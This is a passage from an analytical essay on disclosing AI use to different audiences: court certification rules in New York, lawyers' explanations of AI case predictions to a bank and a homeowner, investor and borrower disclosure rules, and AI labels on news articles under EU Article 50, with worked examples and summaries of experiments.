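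Bad Faith reports that some New York judges order lawyers to say which paragraphs AI drafted, while others accept a one-line certification. *New York*, a list of such orders by the law firm Ropes & Gray, includes a case in which a court told the parties to declare which documents they had prepared with generative AI. Any party that had used it also had to sign a certificate saying they had reviewed the document and verified its accuracy, or the court would strike the filing.

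By contrast, the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the court rules, in force since 1 June 2026. Part 161 sets a policy that lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. It also contains a model rule that any court may adopt. Under that rule, people who use AI must check that the paper contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material, and by signing it they certify that they have done so.

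Each court can therefore choose whether to require the certification. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) made this less clear in its June announcement by presenting careful review as a requirement of Part 161 itself. The difference is small in practice, because anyone who signs a New York court paper already certifies that it contains no false material statements of fact or frivolous arguments.

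| Rule | Must the lawyer disclose AI use? | Must the lawyer certify a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Some individual judges' rules | Yes, in some cases by paragraph | Sometimes |
| New York Senate Bill S2698, not passed when Bad Faith described it | Yes | Yes, that a human reviewed the document |
| Part 161, general policy | No | Only what every signature already certifies |
| Part 161, model rule, where a court adopts it | No | Yes, by signing |
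| Federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan | No | The lawyer must review and verify the content |

Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes the bankruptcy court's rule. A lawyer in New York has to read both Part 161 and the assigned judge's own rules, since Part 161 lets judges adopt different rules.

### Whether judges should know

One argument for disclosure orders is that a clerk can't read every cited case in every filing, and a label could show which filings to check first. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, 600 of them AI-assisted. Twelve of the 600 cite an invented case, and so does one of the other 400. A clerk with time to check 300 filings would find an average of 3.9 of the 13 by choosing at random. If everyone disclosed honestly, the clerk would find an average of six by choosing from the labelled filings instead.

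But if only half of the AI users disclose, and only four of the twelve bad filings are labelled, the clerk would check all 300 labelled filings and find four bad ones, no better than checking 300 filings at random. This seems the more likely result, since a lawyer who hasn't read the cases he cites probably hasn't read the judge's rules either. Even if everyone labels honestly, the labels stop narrowing the search as AI use approaches 100%.

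Software can check whether each cited case exists, regardless of who or what wrote the brief. It is harder to find real cases that the brief misdescribes or important cases that it omits. A label disclosing AI use wouldn't identify those errors, though one that listed the AI-drafted paragraphs might help the clerk decide where to read closely.

Disclosure orders may do more good by changing what lawyers do before filing, since a lawyer who has to sign a separate statement about AI may stop and check the citations. A certification can do this without mentioning AI, but the one in New York's model rule is easy to overlook because the lawyer makes it just by signing the paper, as Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* explains. A separate line reading "I have opened and read every case cited in this brief" would be a better reminder. Lawyers would probably get used to it within a few filings, but a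 false statement would still be hard to excuse.

According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, New York's committee considered disclosure unnecessary because lawyers and parties are already responsible for everything they file, whatever tools they use. It had also noticed that software companies were building AI into everyday applications, which makes "Did you use AI?" hard to answer accurately. Disclosure might also harm the client. If judges react as people did in the experiments on the disclosure penalty, a sound brief could be somewhat less persuasive if it carries an AI label, though none of those experiments tested judges.

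On balance, New York's approach seems right for legal citations, because the judge can check the work and the lawyer is responsible for it. The argument is weaker for other material. Part 161 sensibly does not cover evidence, because a jury can't look up whether AI has altered a video. The model rule covers only papers prepared for a court, so it leaves out a settlement letter to an opponent without a lawyer, who is much more like the tenant than the judge.

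The model rule applies equally to people who represent themselves. They must confirm that every case exists, which a lawyer with a research database can do in minutes. The rule does at least warn them that AI tools can make up citations. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) summarises the courts' separate October advice to lawyers to verify every citation and document the check. That record would help a lawyer who later has to explain a mistake.

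If a judge requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI, the lawyer should tell the client about it before filing the brief. Otherwise the client may learn about it from the public record or the other side, which would probably damage their trust more than hearing it from the lawyer.

### One prediction, two clients

Suppose faulty building work has cost a bank and a homeowner $200,000 each. Both are suing, and each has an offer to settle for $90,000. Going to trial would cost each of them another $40,000 in legal fees, which neither would get back. For each case, a lawyer estimates a 70% chance of winning and then runs an AI model, which estimates 60%.

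Opinion 512 requires the lawyer to discuss the prediction with both clients, because it will influence whether they settle. If the model is self-learning, the lawyer also needs each client's consent before giving it that client's papers. The bank may have guidelines that forbid uploading anything to an AI tool without written approval, while the homeowner may not realise that her file includes her bank statements.

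Let *w* be the chance of winning, *A* the award, *T* the cost of the trial and *O* the offer. On average, going to trial is better than settling when *wA* − *T* > *O*, or

*w* > (*O* + *T*)/*A* = (90,000 + 40,000)/200,000 = 0.65

This is a reasonable test for the bank, which has many lawsuits and can absorb a loss. At the model's estimate of 60%, a trial is worth $80,000 on average, so the bank should take the $90,000. At the lawyer's 70%, it is worth $100,000, so the bank should go to trial. The decision depends on which estimate is better, so the bank's in-house counsel needs to know both and where each came from. A single figure of 65%, with no mention of AI, would hide the disagreement.

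The homeowner can't rely on averages, because she has one case and $60,000 in savings. If she settles, she will have $150,000. If she goes to trial, she will have $220,000 or $20,000. A common way to allow for this is to suppose that each doubling of a person's money is worth the same to them. She should then go to trial only if her chance of winning is above

(ln 150 − ln 20)/(ln 220 − ln 20) = 0.84

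Both estimates are well below 84%, so on these assumptions the advice is the same for either. Her lawyer still has to tell her about the AI, and she may want to go to court for reasons the formula leaves out. But what losing would mean for her matters far more than the model's track record.

The note to the bank's counsel might read:

> Before running [model and version], we put the chance of winning at 70%. The model's estimate was 60%. Going to trial is worth more on average than the offer only if the chance of winning is above 65%, so the two estimates favor different decisions. Of 50 past cases that the model scored near 60%, claimants won 30 (60%, 95% interval 46% to 72%). The model was trained only on cases that reached judgment, so it may be less reliable for cases that would normally settle. We gave it the pleadings and expert reports but not our witness interviews.

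In-house counsel fits Comment 6's description of an experienced client and doesn't need a settlement explained. But she may not know what data the model was trained on, and she can ask whether the witnesses justify the ten points the lawyer added. If she plans to forward the note to a manager who will make the decision, the lawyer should add a plain-language version for the manager.

The homeowner's letter needs different facts:

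> You can take $90,000 now or go to trial. If you win, you will have about $160,000 after legal fees. If you lose, you will get nothing and pay about $40,000. I would expect to win about 70 out of 100 cases like yours. An AI model that we used with your permission estimated about 60. Unlike the model's estimate, mine draws on meeting your witnesses, but I could be wrong too. Because losing would take most of your savings, I advise you to settle. Please don't put this letter into an AI chatbot, since the other side might then be able to ask for it.

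Most in-house counsel wouldn't need the last sentence. Dent advises lawyers to warn clients that using AI to summarise or take notes on their conversations may waive attorney-client privilege, which lets them keep those conversations from the other side. A first-time litigant is unlikely to know this, and may well ask a chatbot for help with a letter about $200,000.

Before the homeowner decides, the lawyer can ask her what would happen if she went to trial and lost. If she says she would be back where she started, she has overlooked the $40,000. The lawyer could also suggest that she get a second opinion, which Comment 6 recognises as appropriate in some circumstances.

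Both clients might reasonably ask whether the lawyer or the model usually predicts better. The firm can find out by recording both estimates in every case, the lawyer's first so that the model's doesn't influence it, and comparing their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of (estimate − result)², where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and lower is better. If the client wins, an estimate of 70% scores 0.09 and one of 60% scores 0.16. If the client loses, they score 0.49 and 0.36. If the model has the lower score over a few hundred cases, the lawyer should tell both clients this and explain any decision to depart from the model's estimate.

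## Telling investors and borrowers

Lawyers judge each client's experience themselves, while financial law mostly divides investors into categories in advance and lets firms tell some investors less. In the United States, these categories depended at first on what buyers could find out and later mainly on how much money they had.

### Buyers who can fend for themselves

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that offers shares to the American public must first register them, which means publishing the details investors need. The Act exempts private offers but doesn't define them, so the Supreme Court had to do so in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, a feed and cereal company with about 7,000 employees, had sold nearly $2 million of unregistered shares to its staff. It argued that the offers were private because they went only to "key employees", a group that included people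 who were ambitious, sympathetic to management and likely to be promoted. The buyers included a stock clerk, a stenographer, an electrician and a bakeshop foreman.

The judges held that the exemption covers offers to people who don't need the Act's protection because they are "able to fend for themselves". An executive might qualify if the job already gives access to the information that registration would reveal, but a stenographer is as much a member of the investing public as her neighbours are. The number of people who received the offer made no difference, and the company had to prove that they didn't need the information.

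This test carries over well to AI disclosure because it depends on what the recipient can find out. It also rightly puts the burden of proof on the person who leaves information out. A solicitor who omits the warning about clause 14 from the company's copy of the lease summary should be able to show that the company's lawyers have the lease.

A test like this leaves sellers guessing until a court rules. In 1982 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted a simpler one. A person counts as an "accredited investor" with an income above $200,000, or $300,000 with a spouse, or with a net worth above $1 million, which since 2010 has excluded the family home. Companies can sell private investments to these people without the detailed disclosures that other buyers must get. The SEC has never raised the figures for inflation, so millions more people now count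 as able to fend for themselves, though inflation has not made them any better at judging investments. By its staff's estimate, the share of American households that qualify rose from 1.8% in 1983 to 18.5% in 2022.

Regulators do adjust a separate threshold, which determines which clients an adviser may charge a performance-based fee. Its net worth test rose from $2.2 million to $2.7 million on 29 June 2026 (Goodwin, *SEC Raises Advisers Act "Qualified Client" Dollar-Based Thresholds*, 2026). According to Dinsmore's *SEC Raises Qualified Client Threshold*, the SEC assumes that investors with large portfolios are either sophisticated or able to pay for information.

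### Whether wealth tracks understanding

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), the SEC looks for accredited investors to have financial sophistication, the ability to bear a loss, and access to information. Wealth is good evidence that someone can bear a loss. It is weaker evidence of access to information, since a rich person can hire an adviser but may not, and even weaker evidence of sophistication.

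Richer people tend to score better on tests of financial knowledge, but the link breaks down with age. In *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (2017), Finke, Howe and Huston found that scores fall by about one percentage point a year after age 60, while people's confidence in their financial decisions does not fall. American households are typically wealthiest in their late sixties and early seventies. A wealth test therefore admits many people when their knowledge is declining and they are unlikely to notice.

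Critics described in American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition* also object that the rule keeps knowledgeable people of modest means out of investments with higher potential returns. Since 2020, people with certain securities licences have qualified regardless of wealth (*Accredited Investor Definition Security Tokens*). Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of "Accredited Investor"* describes a bill that would let anyone qualify by passing an exam that a financially sophisticated person would be unlikely to fail. An exam would measure subject knowledge far better than wealth does, but it wouldn't show whether the person knows how AI tools fail or has the documents needed to check a particular recommendation.

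The European Union's MiFID II directive sorts investors into three categories. Retail clients get the most protection, professional clients get less, and eligible counterparties, mostly banks and other financial institutions, get the least. Pension funds count as professional clients, as do companies that meet two of three size tests.

An individual can ask to be treated as professional but must usually meet two of three conditions: an average of ten significant trades a quarter over the past year, a portfolio above €500,000, and at least a year in a relevant financial job. The firm must also assess the person's expertise and warn them in writing about the protections they will lose. Wealth alone isn't enough, which improves on the American rule, but frequent trading is poor evidence of understanding. The directive treats local authorities as retail clients by default, however much money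 they manage. Professional clients can ask for retail protection, and a firm can similarly offer its fuller AI notice to anyone who wants it.

### What regulators ask about AI

In *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says that firms serving retail clients should be open about the role AI plays in their investment decisions. Whatever they tell clients about it must be clear, fair and not misleading. Firms that use chatbots should say so during the conversation. The statement also covers employees who use a tool such as ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. A firm that doesn't know what its staff use can't be sure that its notices are true.

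ESMA does not specify how much detail a client needs. Under its proportionality principle, testing should be stricter where AI has more influence on the service, and a firm could reasonably scale its disclosure the same way. ESMA is more specific in its separate guidelines on automated advice, which ask firms to explain how far people are involved and how the client can reach a person. Since August 2026, the AI Act's Article 50 has also covered chatbots. More rules seem unlikely to mean more notices, because ESMA plans to streamline disclosure and reduce information overload for investors, according to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026*. AI is one of ESMA's supervisory priorities for 2027, as Hodge (2026) reports in *EU's financial regulator prioritizes AI, tokenization as key risks for 2027*.

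Britain's Consumer Duty, by contrast, has required financial firms since July 2023 to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand and that equip them to make timely, informed decisions. They must take account of customers' characteristics, including vulnerability, and the product's complexity. Where appropriate, they must test communications beforehand and, in one-to-one conversations, ask whether the customer has understood.

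A bare label such as "AI may have been used" can't satisfy a rule like that. The duty is close to calibrated disclosure and includes testing, but it doesn't list facts that every customer must be told.

Many firms still fall short on consumer testing. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 38 firms for a review published in March 2026 and described in Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding*. Financial Institutions News lists the weaknesses the FCA found in firms' promotions, including too much emphasis on benefits and "limited or no consumer testing".

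A review prompted by AI left the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers' responsibility unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, but clarification is expected on how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) presents them as help in applying the existing rules, but a lawyer writing in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) complained that they explain little about what the regulator expects. In November the FCA set out expectations for AI agents, and firms must communicate transparently about these agents, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

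American advisers work under older duties that don't mention AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, reminded firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A broker is therefore responsible for a misleading email whether a person or a model wrote it. The notice created no duty to tell clients about AI.

Investment advisers owe their clients full and fair disclosure of all material facts. In its 2019 interpretation of that duty, the SEC accepts that the detail can differ between institutional and retail clients, because institutions usually have more capacity to analyse complex conflicts. The SEC also rejects saying that an adviser "may" have a conflict when the conflict actually exists, which is one more reason to avoid "AI may have been used".

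The SEC has also punished firms for overstating their use of AI, since a notice can mislead by claiming too much as well as too little. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled people about their use of AI. Outside government, Randall (2026) reports on guidance for financial planners in *Global CFP body says using AI doesn't change responsibility to clients*. About two-thirds of planners' firms already use AI.

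### The coin jars

Financial regulation has relied on disclosure for decades, especially for conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains from recommending one product over another. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy against such conflicts includes disclosure. An experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed how disclosure can fail.

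Participants estimated how much money was in several jars of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for closer guesses. Other participants, the advisers, could examine the jars, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. The others earned more when it was high, and the researchers disclosed this to half of those advisers' estimators.

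| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| How far the estimator marked the suggestion down | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made estimators more sceptical, and they marked the advice down by another $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the guesses still rose by $1.33. Advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.68 more than advisers paid for accuracy, and estimators corrected for less than half of that. When the conflict was disclosed rather than hidden, estimators earned less and their advisers earned more.

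Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has given a warning feels freer to act badly because the listener can no longer complain of being misled. The estimators' mistake is easier to understand, since they knew the direction of the bias but not its size, and a number is hard to ignore even when its source is unreliable.

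In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found support for both mechanisms. They also found a remedy in showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side. In later experiments, Sah and colleagues found that disclosure could lower trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, because turning it down now seemed like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

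Other researchers have argued that the coin-jar experiments leave out the reputation, feedback and sanctions that discipline real advisers. Deck and Tracy added reputation to a similar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the laboratory results disagree, but they think the experiments where disclosure works best make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

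### How far the result applies to AI

A solicitor who uses AI to summarise a lease gains nothing from a missing break clause, so has no reason to exaggerate strategically. An estimator who learned of the conflict of interest could discount the suggestion, but a tenant who learns that AI wrote the summary can't correct for a clause it left out. Errors in AI-assisted work are also unintentional, and on Cain and Banker's argument a bare notice should work less well against such errors than against deliberate bias.

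Moral licensing is more of a worry. Once the solicitor has told the tenant to compare the summary with clause 14, checking it carefully may seem less urgent. In the first lease example, the average loss without a notice was £1,000. If the notice led the solicitor to review less carefully and the error rate rose from 2% to *x*, the average loss with the notice, including its costs, would be

20,000*x* + 30 + 100(1 − *x*)

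This exceeds £1,000 once *x* is above about 4.4%. The notice would then do more harm than good, even though tenants were catching the same share of errors as before. The coin jars don't show whether solicitors would relax this much. A firm can find out by auditing its summaries before and after it introduces a notice.

The coin-jar experiment applies directly when the AI itself serves a conflict of interest. A firm could train a recommendation tool to favour its own funds, and the adviser using it might not know. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise such conflicts rather than just disclose them, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The experiment supports the idea behind the proposal. Telling a client "An AI model chose this fund, and we earn more if you buy it" would probably not correct the bias. Comparing the recommendation with one from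 an adviser who has no stake in it would help more.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

By the time a borrower receives a rejection letter, the lender has usually finished using the AI, so the borrower has no recommendation to accept or reject. The useful thing to tell the borrower is why the loan was denied.

American law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant about a refusal, and must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and a chance to dispute it. Both laws apply whether or not an AI model made the decision, and a lender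 can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal.

Regulation B's official commentary accepts two methods for finding the principal reasons for a denial based on a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
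|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 20 | 55 | 60 |
| Payment history | 90 | 85 | 115 |
| Age of accounts | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Income | 70 | 58 | 75 |
| Total | 210 | 243 | 300 |

By the first method, the reasons are card debt (35 points short) and the age of the accounts (15 short). By the second, they are card debt (40 short), payment history (25) and the age of the accounts (20). Her payment history was better than that of people who got loans, so the second letter might lead her to work on something that didn't need fixing. The first method seems better for a borrower who wants to know what to change. Raising her card-debt score to 55 would have brought her total to 245, which would have been enough by itself.

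A rejected borrower who is told "Your report shows card balances at 85% of your limits" can check the report, discover that it includes a balance she paid off in March, and apply again. Telling her only that "An AI model assessed your application" gives her nothing to act on. Many modern models don't simply add up points, so lenders have to estimate how much each factor contributed, and those estimates depend on the comparison group they choose.

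EU law requires reasons and, increasingly, notice that a decision was automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

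The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. A lender that refuses a consumer credit must tell them without delay. If the assessment relied on automated processing, the lender must also disclose that and the consumer's right to a human assessment. The notice of automation is useful here because the borrower can respond by requesting that assessment. The AI Act classes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and would add a duty to tell people when such a system is used to make decisions about them. That duty was due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for credit scoring until December 2027.

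### One portfolio model, two clients

An investment firm in Britain uses an AI model to recommend how much a client should hold in shares, with the rest in bonds. One client is a pension fund. The other is a retiree with £300,000 who draws £15,000 a year. The model uses a standard formula for the share of the money to put into shares,

*w* = *m*/(*g*·*s*²)

where *m* is how much more shares are expected to return each year than bonds, *s* is how much share returns vary, and *g* measures how much the client dislikes risk. With *m* = 4%, *s* = 16% and *g* = 3, the recommendation for both clients is 52%.

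That figure is sensitive to *m*. If *m* is really 3%, the answer is 39%, and if it is 5%, the answer is 65%. Fifty years of returns aren't enough to show which is right, since the 95% interval around an average of 4% runs from about −0.4% to 8.4%. Unlike the pension fund's analysts, the retiree can't judge a forecast like that, but she knows better than anyone whether *g* is right. If the questionnaire had given her a *g* of 5 instead of 3, the recommendation would have been 31%, a bigger change than a one-point error in the forecast would cause.

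The firm's first job is to remove a conflict. If it earns more from shares than from bonds, it should charge both clients the same fee whatever they hold, since disclosing the difference would probably not protect them. Then it can write to the pension fund:

> The proposed 52% in shares comes from [Model and version]. This assumes that shares return 4 points a year more than bonds, with volatility of 16% and risk aversion of 3. At 3 points the proposal would be 39%, and at 5 points 65%. The 4-point forecast is an average of 50 years of returns (95% interval −0.4 to 8.4 points). J. Osei checked the inputs against your mandate but did not test the forecast against other models.

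The British rules that replaced MiFID II treat a pension fund as a professional client, but the trustees who vote on the proposal may not be professionals. Scheme members normally nominate at least a third of them. The firm should ask who will read the note, and add a page in plain language if any of them are not professionals.

The retiree is a retail client, so the Consumer Duty applies to her letter:

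> We suggest keeping about £156,000 of your £300,000 in shares. If shares fell by 40%, as they have before, you would lose about £62,000, which is roughly four years of your withdrawals. An AI model based this suggestion on your answers in March, when you told us you could wait ten years for your savings to recover. If that isn't true now, phone Joan Osei before you agree. She has checked the plan. Our fee is the same whatever you choose.

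Joan can ask her on the phone how much she would have left after a fall like that. If she says about £238,000, the letter has worked. Joan should also give her a few days to decide after the call, because the experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest suggest that people find it harder to turn down advice in front of the person who gave it.

An investor with £3 million would count as accredited under American law, and her wealth would count in her favour under MiFID II's portfolio test. She should still get the same letter as a smaller investor, with larger numbers, because the extra money would help her survive a bad year but wouldn't help her understand what the model had assumed.

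## Telling news readers

An investment firm can send different letters to a pension fund and a retiree, but a newspaper publishes the same article for everyone. A story about a new blood pressure drug may reach a cardiologist, a patient who takes the drug and a student who reads only the headline. The editor can't fit the AI notice to what each reader knows, but she can base it on what the AI contributed and how much harm a mistake could do.

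A large readership has one advantage, which is that a single expert who spots an error can get it corrected for everyone. If one reader in 10,000 would notice a particular mistake and report it, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)*ⁿ*

That is 99% for an article with 50,000 readers and 18% for a local paper's article with 2,000. A notice in a newspaper can therefore be useful largely because a few readers check the story and report errors. They need sources to check and an address to write to. Their corrections come too late for people who read the story on the first morning, so the newsroom still has to check it before publication.

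### Article 50(4) and its editorial exception

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires disclosure of text that AI has generated or altered if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets this duty broadly in its guidelines. An article for paying subscribers counts as published, while a message to a small closed group does not. Public interest covers politics, the courts, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The Commission says the duty applies to an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but not to an AI-written fantasy novel.

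A publisher can leave the label off if it meets two conditions. First, a person must have reviewed the text, or an editor must have exercised real control over it. Second, a person or company must hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. The Commission also wants that party's contact details to be easy to find.

Review means that people who know the subject deliberately examine the article's substance and at least check its facts. A quick read, a spelling check, a hurried approval or a check by another AI system doesn't count, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody has applied to the article.

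Any substantive AI change after an editor's sign-off also cancels the exception. If an editor checks and approves an AI-drafted story at noon, and an hour later the paper's software uses AI to rewrite it for the phone app, the app version needs a label or another check.

The exception covers only text. A realistic AI-generated picture showing a real street after a flood that never happened needs a label even if the editor-in-chief approved it. A chatbot on the news site comes under a separate duty in Article 50(1).

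The guidelines are not binding, but breaking the rule can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Publishers can sign a voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), to help show that they comply. Media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must set up a review policy and name whoever is responsible, but they don't have to record each review. An inspector may therefore struggle to find out whether anyone checked a particular article. California's exemption for doctors' messages has the same weakness.

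### Whether the exception is too wide

With the exception, a label on a news article should mean that nobody responsible has checked it, which is useful to know. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles a day, 70 of them drafted with AI, and editors check all but four of the 70 and all of the other 30. If 10% of unchecked articles and 1% of checked ones contain a serious error, the four labelled articles are ten times as likely to contain one as the rest. If all 70 were labelled, the labelled articles would have an error rate of 1.5%, compared with 1% for the others, and readers could reasonably ignore a difference that small.

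Readers can't learn from the label whether an editor has checked the text. The EU's icon shows the letters "AI" with the word "generated" or "modified", and the code's drafters intended it to tell people about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. Its meaning becomes even less clear when an outlet voluntarily puts it on articles its editors have checked. Outlets could solve this by adding "No editor has checked this text" where that is true.

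Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, think the exception is too wide. They argue that newsrooms exercise some editorial control over everything they publish, so if the exception is read broadly, the duty to disclose would hardly ever apply. They also argue that checking the facts doesn't change who wrote the article, and that readers should be able to choose between human and AI authors. They would exempt a text only if a journalist had transformed it, not just paraphrased it, though they see no need for a notice when AI helped only with research.

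Piasecki and colleagues support this with an experiment in which 227 Dutch people saw a headline about a museum donation or about immigration, labelled as written by a journalist or by AI. People wanted to know the source whether or not the topic was controversial. Since it is also hard to predict which stories will become of public interest, they suggest that labelling all AI-generated news might work better and increase trust.

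Their point about authorship is strongest for a column or an eyewitness report, where readers want to hear from a particular person. It is weaker for a summary of a council meeting, which people read to find out what the council decided. The suggestion that labels might increase trust has less support.

### Three stories from an invented outlet

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, tested AI labels on 1,483 Americans. Each participant read one of three real AI-generated articles, about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The articles appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Half the participants saw a label above the story saying that the outlet had used AI to generate it. Independently of that, half saw a list of links at the end to the news reports the AI had drawn on.

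Readers who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for readers who saw no label. The gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a reader who saw the label would trust the outlet less than a reader who didn't about 55% of the time. The label made no significant difference to how accurate or fair the article seemed, so readers apparently thought less of the outlet for publishing AI articles, but not of the article itself.

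The label lowered trust mainly when the list of sources was missing. The list made no significant difference to trust by itself, so it seems to have eased a doubt that the label raised. A similar list is easy to add to a notice, and the cardiologist can use one. But Toff and Simon asked how accurate the stories seemed, and did not test whether readers could spot a false one. A list of respectable sources might reassure people just as well about an article that misrepresented those sources.

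The label lowered trust only among people who did well on Toff and Simon's four questions about how journalists gather and check news. Its effect was also largest among people who already trusted the news, and it made no difference to those who trusted it least. A newspaper that adds a label may therefore lose the most trust among its most loyal readers. Knowing about AI seems to have the opposite effect to knowing about journalism, as in Nakano and colleagues' experiment, so "sophisticated readers" is too broad a category for an editor to write for.

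The three topics produced similar results, though the groups were too small to rule out differences. Nobody had any loyalty to Intelligent Press, and its name may have made people suspect AI. Almost a fifth of the commenters who saw no label mentioned AI anyway, so the label's true effect could be larger.

At the end of the study, more than 80% of participants said that news organisations should tell people when they use AI. Of those, 78% wanted a note explaining how the organisation had used it. Among participants who had seen no label, 15% said they didn't need to know as long as the outlet stood by its reporting.

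### Bylines that leave readers guessing

An explanatory note is more useful than a byline because readers interpret AI bylines in very different ways. The University of Kansas's *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment that Alyssa Appelman, Steve Bien-Aimé and two colleagues reported in two papers. Participants all read the same story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame, with one of five bylines. These credited a staff writer alone, AI alone, or a staff writer with an AI tool, with AI assistance or with AI collaboration.

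Most readers thought that people had done most of the work, whichever byline they saw. Some imagined that AI had helped with research, others that it had written a first draft. Even "written by staff writer" made readers suspect AI, because it didn't name anyone. An editor may have a clear distinction in mind between "assistance" and "collaboration", but these readers had to guess what the difference was.

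The researchers also asked readers what share of the work AI had done. Readers who guessed a higher share found the article less credible, whatever the byline. That judgement may have influenced the guesses, since a reader who finds a story unconvincing may decide that AI wrote it. Either way, the byline didn't give readers the information they wanted, which Bien-Aimé described as "how much work they thought the human did".

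A newsroom can make clear who did what by naming people and tasks: "Maria Silva interviewed the scientists and wrote this story. An AI model translated the Korean study, and a Korean-speaking chemist checked the passages we quote." Graphics are riskier. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, designed and tested visual displays of human and AI work on news articles, and caution that such displays can change what readers think the AI did.

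### What 47 studies add up to

Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, reviewed 47 studies of how people respond to AI's part in journalism. They separated authorship (whether people think a journalist or AI produced the story) from disclosure (whether a label or statement tells them). They then counted how many of the results they could extract pointed in each direction.

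| What the studies tested | Raised it | No effect | Mixed | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authorship, effect on credibility | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| AI authorship, effect on trust | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Disclosure, effect on credibility | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure, effect on trust | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Licenji and Hoxha conclude that readers don't penalize AI authorship uniformly, and that their reactions depend on the topic, the outlet and whether they know that a person oversaw the work. They also think a notice is more likely to cause doubt if it suggests full automation and doesn't mention who is accountable. They suggest that people can accept an article's facts while disliking how the outlet made it, which would explain why Toff and Simon's label lowered trust in the outlet but not belief in the story.

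The counts are weak evidence that labels are harmless. The typical study had about 336 participants. If it had split them evenly between a label and no label, it would have had about a 60% chance of missing an effect as large as the one Toff and Simon found. Some of the studies counted as finding no effect were therefore too small to detect a real one.

The evidence on disclosure is particularly thin. Only ten of the 47 studies looked at it, and only one of those looked at it alone. Some of the ten didn't vary a label. The only positive result comes from an experiment that showed an AI model's fact-checks beside headlines, which is different from telling readers that AI wrote the story. The experiments by Toff and Simon and by Altay and Gilardi are not among the ten, although Licenji and Hoxha cite both. Licenji did the screening and coding alone and couldn't obtain the full text of 29 reports.

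Licenji and Hoxha treat the wording of a notice as a design choice, but found too little evidence to tell an editor which wording to use.

### Why newsrooms disagree

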